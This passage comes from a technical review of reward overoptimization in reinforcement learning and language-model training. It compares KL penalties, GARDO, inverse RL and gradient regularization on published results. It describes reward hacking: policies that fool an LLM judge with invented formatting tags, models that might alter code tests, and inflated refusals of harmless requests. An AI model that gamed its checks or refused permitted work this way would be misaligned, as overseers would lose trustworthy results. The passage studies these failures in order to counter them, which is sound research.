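$$U(x)=w(\hat R(x))-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^Kw(\hat R_k(x)),$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats, $\hat R$ is the reward being optimized and the $\hat R_k$ are $K$ auxiliary reward models. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the optimized reward but only 20% on average on the others, $U$ is 0.7. GARDO penalizes roughly the 10% of images with the highest values. It also rewards diversity among good images, and it replaces the reference with the current policy whenever the KL passes a threshold or enough updates have gone by.

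He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render readable text and, separately, to draw requested combinations of objects. HPSv3, which they did not use in training, is a model that predicts which images people prefer.

| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
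| KL penalty on everything | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reached the scores of unpenalized training while losing much less image quality. But an ordinary KL penalty kept HPSv3 higher than GARDO did on both tasks, and without the diversity term, GARDO's HPSv3 fell below the original model's on both. GARDO also used two of the other quality measures, Aesthetic and ImageReward, to choose which images to penalize, so they are weaker evidence.

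GARDO's selective penalty helped most when the task required something not seen in training. After training on images of one to nine objects, models asked for ten objects drew exactly ten 38% of the time with GARDO, 28% without a penalty and 9% with a KL penalty of 0.04. The original model did so 1% of the time.

Replacing the reference is risky when the disagreement test misses an error. Repeated tilting at the same strength adds the exponents, so $n$ rounds at $\beta$ equal a single round at $\beta/n$. For the truck driver, one round at $\beta=2$ earns 1.34, two rounds earn 1.14 and four earn −4.19. Each round looks equally cautious when measured from its own reference, so an engineer who resets the reference should also track the total distance from the original clone.

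GARDO's main limitation, according to He and colleagues, is that it needs auxiliary reward models. Several are available for image generation, trained by other people on separate data, but someone with a single set of driving recordings usually has none.

### Capping the learned reward

An engineer could also stop training when the learned reward reaches a certain level. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the learned reward below the threshold where overoptimization begins. The learned reward stayed near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Finding the threshold also requires experiments with the gold reward or something equivalent.

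In the truck example, many policies have the same learned reward. The best KL penalties raise the learned reward by about 0.132. Moving probability from A to B could produce that increase, with a true reward of 1.42, but so could moving a quarter as much probability from A to C, with a true reward of 0.93.

### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement methods accept a new policy only when they can establish from the data, with high confidence, that it is no worse than the demonstrator. A typical method trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses another part to calculate a lower confidence limit on its gain over the demonstrator. If the limit is below zero, the method keeps the demonstrator's policy. Another version changes the policy only for actions recorded often enough and copies the demonstrator elsewhere.

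With true rewards, this addresses the right risk, which is that a policy looks good by chance. With a learned reward, the confidence limit covers sampling error but not errors in the reward. Consider a candidate that always takes C. Its estimated gain over the driver is 3.70 on average, and the estimate's standard error is about $158/\sqrt n$ for $n$ recordings. These are the approximate lower limits at 95% confidence:

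| Recordings | Lower limit on the gain | Decision | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.5 | Reject | −11.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | Accept | −11.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | Accept | −11.3 |

The method rejects the disastrous policy only while there is too little data. Requiring a minimum number of recordings per action fails the same way, since C eventually reaches any fixed minimum.

A stronger test would require the candidate to be no worse than the demonstrator under every plausible true reward. If demonstrations are the only evidence, the plausible rewards include a trivial one that gives 0 to recorded behavior and −1 to everything else. Any policy that departs from the recorded behavior scores below the demonstrator under that reward, so it fails the test. Other rewards that fit the demonstrations may also rule out changes within the recorded behavior.

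Expert labels can narrow the set. If they establish that $r$ is at least some value, the occupancy theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain, and an engineer can accept a policy when that bound is positive. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of $r$. If C is missing from the labels, $r$ appears to be 1, and the theorem seems to guarantee a gain from a policy that always takes C.

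### A procedure

Labels on actions the new policy proposes are probably the most informative. Experts can judge these actions in recorded states without anyone carrying them out. At $\beta=0.5$, about half of the truck policy's proposals are C, so ten judgments would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. At $\beta=2$, only 0.6% are C, and a 95% chance would require nearly 500 judgments. A weakly constrained policy is therefore useful for finding errors in the reward, even though nobody should deploy it.

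An engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the learned reward's offset, and divide the reward by its standard deviation under the clone. Train several reward networks, on different kinds of data if possible.
2. Train policies at a range of strengths around a published default, from nearly pure cloning to almost no constraint. Add a cloned policy, a zero-reward policy and a reversed-reward policy as controls, and give each the same amount of tuning.
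3. Use offline selection to choose learning rates and network sizes at each strength, but not to choose the strength.
4. For each policy, record the total KL per episode, the largest increase in any action's probability, and every reward network's estimate of the gain over the clone. Discard a policy if any network ranks it below the clone.
5. Show experts the proposals of the weakly constrained policies next to the clone's, without saying which is which. Forbid or relabel the harmful actions they find, then retrain and repeat with new states.
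6. Judge the remaining policies the same way. Find the weakest constraint at which the experts see no loss compared with the clone, then tighten it until the KL is a quarter or less of its value there. In the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, the true reward peaked at between a quarter and a seventh of the KL at which exploitation began.

Without experts, steps 5 and 6 are impossible and the choice of strength depends on assumptions. The cloned policy is then safer to deploy unless there is independent evidence that the learned reward is right where the new policy differs from the cloned one. Even with experts, the final policy needs broader testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests for language models, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

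The procedure needs far fewer scored proposals to detect a disastrous policy than to confirm a small gain. At $\beta=0.5$, about 20 proposals would be enough to show that the truck policy is far worse than the driver. At $\beta=2$, it would take about 2,000 to detect the gain of 0.055 reliably, even if the driver's average were already known.

It can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. An expert who sees an insulin dose that is slightly too small may reasonably approve it, although the same choice every hour would make the patient ill. Showing experts whole predicted trajectories would help if the dynamics model were accurate, but the model is least accurate in states nobody recorded. For the same reason, judgments in recorded states can't show what the policy will do in a new kind of situation. And if the experts share a mistaken belief about what is good, asking them for more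 labels won't expose it.

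## What has this constraint done in training language models?

The best-known use of a penalty for leaving a cloned policy is in training chatbots. Developers collect example answers written by people or by a stronger model, fine-tune a language model to predict them, and then optimize a reward while penalizing the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that this supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning with the example answers as demonstrations, so the fine-tuned model is the cloned policy.

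Unlike a driving policy, a language model can be run any number of times without a dynamics model, because each token it writes is just added to the text. A fixed set of example answers therefore limits only what the learner can find out about the reward.

The correspondence is usually incomplete because the reward comes from human comparisons or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured, the BSPO results and the tests of pessimistic reward models all relied on rewards learned from comparisons, and the teacher that learned to say nothing was maximizing another model's ratings. Only a few studies infer the reward from the example answers.

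### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Sun and van der Schaar use a classifier as the reward. The obvious version, trained to distinguish demonstrations from the initial model's answers, can rely on word choice or formatting because the demonstrator is a person or a different model. A policy that optimizes this reward would then copy the demonstrator's style without giving better answers.

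Their solution is to leave the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. It learns to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. Both come from the same model, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, a perfect classifier gives the reward

$$\hat R(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. This has the same form as the coherent reward of Watson and colleagues, with the initial model as the prior.

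Optimizing this reward moves the policy further in the same direction as fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 10% to 20%. With a KL penalty measured from the fine-tuned model and a coefficient of $\beta=1$, the optimized policy refuses 36% of the time. That is an improvement if fine-tuning stopped short of the demonstrator's behavior, but it overshoots if 20% was already right.

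Sun and van der Schaar tested the reward with best-of-$n$ sampling from the fine-tuned model, where the number of samples limits how far the policy can move. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to two sets of prompts, one testing harmlessness and the other helpfulness. GPT-4 also judged the results:

| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
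| Against the fine-tuned model | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
| Against best-of-$n$ with a preference-based reward | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |

The gain over fine-tuning alone is large. The comparison with the preference-based reward is less certain, because GPT-4 may rate answers more highly when they resemble its own. The policies were also small, with at most 2 billion parameters.

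### A KL penalty inside the inference

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, build the constraint into the inference of the reward. They look for the reward whose KL-penalized optimum makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_{\hat R}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_{\hat R}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the tilted policy for $\hat R$. The updates work as in the maximum-entropy method. The inferred reward explains how the demonstrator differs from the reference at a particular $\beta$. With a perfect fit, optimizing the reward at the same $\beta$ reproduces the demonstrator, and a smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference. This provides a natural default for the constraint strength, though the default leads to imitation.

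If the reward can be any function, the best fit reproduces the recorded answers exactly, just as unlimited fine-tuning would. Any advantage over fine-tuning must therefore come from limits on the reward or on its training. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that are equally likely under the reference model, only one of which appears in the data. Fine-tuning gives that answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, their method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% when $R=\beta$ and 91% when $R=3\beta$. The rest of the probability stays on the other two answers, which were already plausible under the reference model.

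One of Li and colleagues' two algorithms trains an explicit reward model on all the demonstrations, then optimizes a policy against it. This is the closest any of these studies comes to freezing a reward learned from demonstrations and then optimizing it under a constraint. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy scored higher than one fine-tuned on the same 10,000 demonstrations. However, they used an existing reward model both to select those demonstrations and to judge the results, so the experiment shows how to make better use of good demonstrations but not how to find them.

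The other algorithm needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy to raise the probability of a demonstrated answer relative to one of the policy's own, with both probabilities measured against the reference. On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned, this raised the average score on six standard tests from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that is a special case of this algorithm, reached 61.02.

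### Training a critic alongside the policy

Two later methods keep updating the reward while the policy trains. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, in which one language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a smaller reward for a tie. The training objective also includes a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. Training starts from a general instruction-following model, not from one trained to imitate the expert answers.

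| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Much of the gain probably comes from learning to reason before answering. The expert answers contain no reasoning, so fine-tuning on them cannot teach it. On the number puzzle, RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096, while fine-tuning scored 40.7% regardless of the limit.

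A critic that keeps learning can correct its own mistakes, but it can also forget. Cai and colleagues train the critic partly on a store of all past answers. Without this store, the smallest model's accuracy on the mathematics task fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same accuracy as with fine-tuning. They also removed four other components one at a time, but these tests kept the KL penalty, so they do not show how much it contributed. For every method, they kept the version with the best validation score, which on the mathematics tasks amounts to early stopping based on true accuracy.

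*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its classifier treats the expert's solutions, and any policy solution that reaches the same final answer, as good. It treats other policy solutions, and expert solutions with errors inserted, as bad. Because the policy's text appears in both groups, the classifier can't rely on style. But when the expert's answer is correct, checking for a match is almost the same as automatically checking for correctness, so the reward depends on more than imitation.

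This method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the clearest success, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 70.1% to 85.8% when the classifier scored only the end of each solution, but was 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues observed that the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, particularly with frequent scoring. Updating the reward during training therefore does not reliably prevent exploitation. They also warn that the classifier's accuracy may fall toward 50% without the policy improving.

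### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

Demonstrations can also restrain a policy whose reward comes from elsewhere. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with an existing reward model. Instead of maximizing its score, they train the policy to match the score of a human answer $y_d$ to the same prompt:

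$$R'(x,y)=-\big(\hat R(x,y)-\hat R(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

An answer with an extremely high score is now as bad as one with an extremely low score. The truck driver's average learned reward is 1.303, so the best policy always takes the action with the learned reward closest to that average, which is staying behind the truck (A). This policy avoids overtaking on a blind bend (C) but also gives up overtaking on a clear stretch (B), so it earns a true reward of 1, less than the driver's 1.288.

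On a task of writing positive movie reviews, unconstrained optimization reached almost the maximum reward with text that a judge model rated completely unnatural. Matching the demonstrations' reward scores avoided this and did about as well as a carefully tuned KL penalty.

In the summarization task, a policy that matched the score of human summaries still differed from them in other ways. Its average score was 4.17, against 4.14 for the human summaries, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens instead of 40. When Rita and colleagues added length as a second target, the average length fell to 39 tokens. The judge rated 99% of these summaries successful, compared with 76% after fine-tuning alone. Unlike a KL penalty, which discourages any unlikely text, this method needs a separate target for each quality that the reward model does not capture.

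### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of leaving it out, and a 2025 report on Kimi as an example of keeping it to stabilize training. These reports don't show what the largest laboratories do now. The textbook statement that most implementations still use a KL penalty may be about training on human preferences, in which case it is compatible with these examples.

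When a reliable check grades the answers, there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference, because the check stays accurate even on unusual answers. The penalty then prevents little exploitation and limits improvement most on the hardest problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With $\beta=0.25$, the best penalized policy raises the reference's success rate from 50% to 98% on one problem, but only from 1% to 36% on a harder one. Without the penalty, the policy could reach 100% on both.

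### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues propose a different restraint. Let $J(\phi)$ be the expected learned reward of a model with parameters $\phi$. Gradient regularization maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The penalty is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. It does not measure distance from the starting model at all.

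Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploited rewards tend to form narrow peaks. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a learned reward that scores two similar answers very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that frequent jumps like this make the reward model worse at predicting preferences, and that a flat maximum limits how often the policy produces them. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't cover text directly.

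To apply the penalty, training computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, is used to reduce the steepness. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The truck example shows a weakness of the penalty. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per action, with probabilities proportional to the parameters' exponentials, the squared gradient is 1.125 when the policy chooses B and C equally often, but zero when it always chooses C. The penalty therefore discourages moving toward C but does not penalize a policy that always chooses it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a reward peak that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in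 their experiments.

With rewards learned from preferences, gradient regularization beat a KL penalty at all three model sizes tested. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 26.3% after fine-tuning, 44.2% after unrestrained training, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The strength of each method was tuned and training was stopped early according to the win rate, so an engineer without access to the true reward might see a different ranking.

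They also found that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy can work better than lowering $\beta$, although the two are equivalent in theory. For a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single $\beta$ they tried matched this. They attribute the difference to flatter maxima. Resets made almost no difference for one of the other three models.

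### Where exploitation remains

Models exploit the reward again when a language model's judgment replaces an exact check. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics with two rewards. One used fixed rules to check the answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 given by a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy on test questions.

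| Training | Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When rules supplied the reward, the KL penalty gave no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. When a judge supplied the reward, training the larger model without a constraint reduced its accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, which is reward exploitation in the strict sense. Policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, but accuracy was still 12 points lower than with gradient regularization.

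Rule-based rewards can cause milder problems. Without the constraint, the smaller model earned the reward for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers. In another experiment, on harder mathematics, accuracy on most groups of questions declined after the first 250 steps, although the rule checked only whether answers were right. That looks more like unstable training than exploitation, since answering more questions correctly would have earned more reward. Checks of code are easier to exploit, because a model may be able to change the tests instead of solving the problem.

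### Removing the exploited part of the reward

If developers know what a policy exploits, they can correct the reward and constrain the policy less. *ODIN* did this for answer length in 2024, after finding that a heavier KL penalty limited length only by also limiting quality. Its reward model has two outputs that together predict human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the policy then optimizes only the second. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected reward scored that answer higher only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%.

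In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find the exploited features after training has finished. They treat the trained model as the demonstrator and infer what reward would explain its behavior. If training found the best KL-penalized policy, the tilting formula makes that reward $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model (the one before reward training), plus a constant for each prompt. Because a whole answer counts as one action, the reward is determined up to that constant, and up to scale if $\beta$ is unknown. Their method, IR³, needs only samples from the two models, which it uses to train a network to pick the trained model's answer out of a group otherwise written by the original model. In tests where the real reward was known, the inferred reward ranked answers similarly, with correlations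 between 0.81 and 0.89.

IR³ then splits the reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal signals into a small number of active features. People supply examples of exploitation, typically 100 to 500, and the method flags features that contribute unusually much to those examples' reward. For a model that wrote overlong answers, it flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition, padding and needless caveats. Retraining then removes the flagged features from the reward or penalizes them.

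| Training | True reward | Learned reward minus true reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exploiting the reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| IR³, flagged features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The first two columns come from one experiment and the last from another. Beigi and colleagues report the KL penalty at only one weight, so the table does not show the best result the penalty could achieve. IR³'s retraining also uses a KL penalty, but it penalizes divergence from the model that exploits the reward. This protects the model's other abilities, but a strong penalty would also preserve the exploitation. Because the method needs labeled examples, it can remove only the kinds of exploitation that someone has already noticed.
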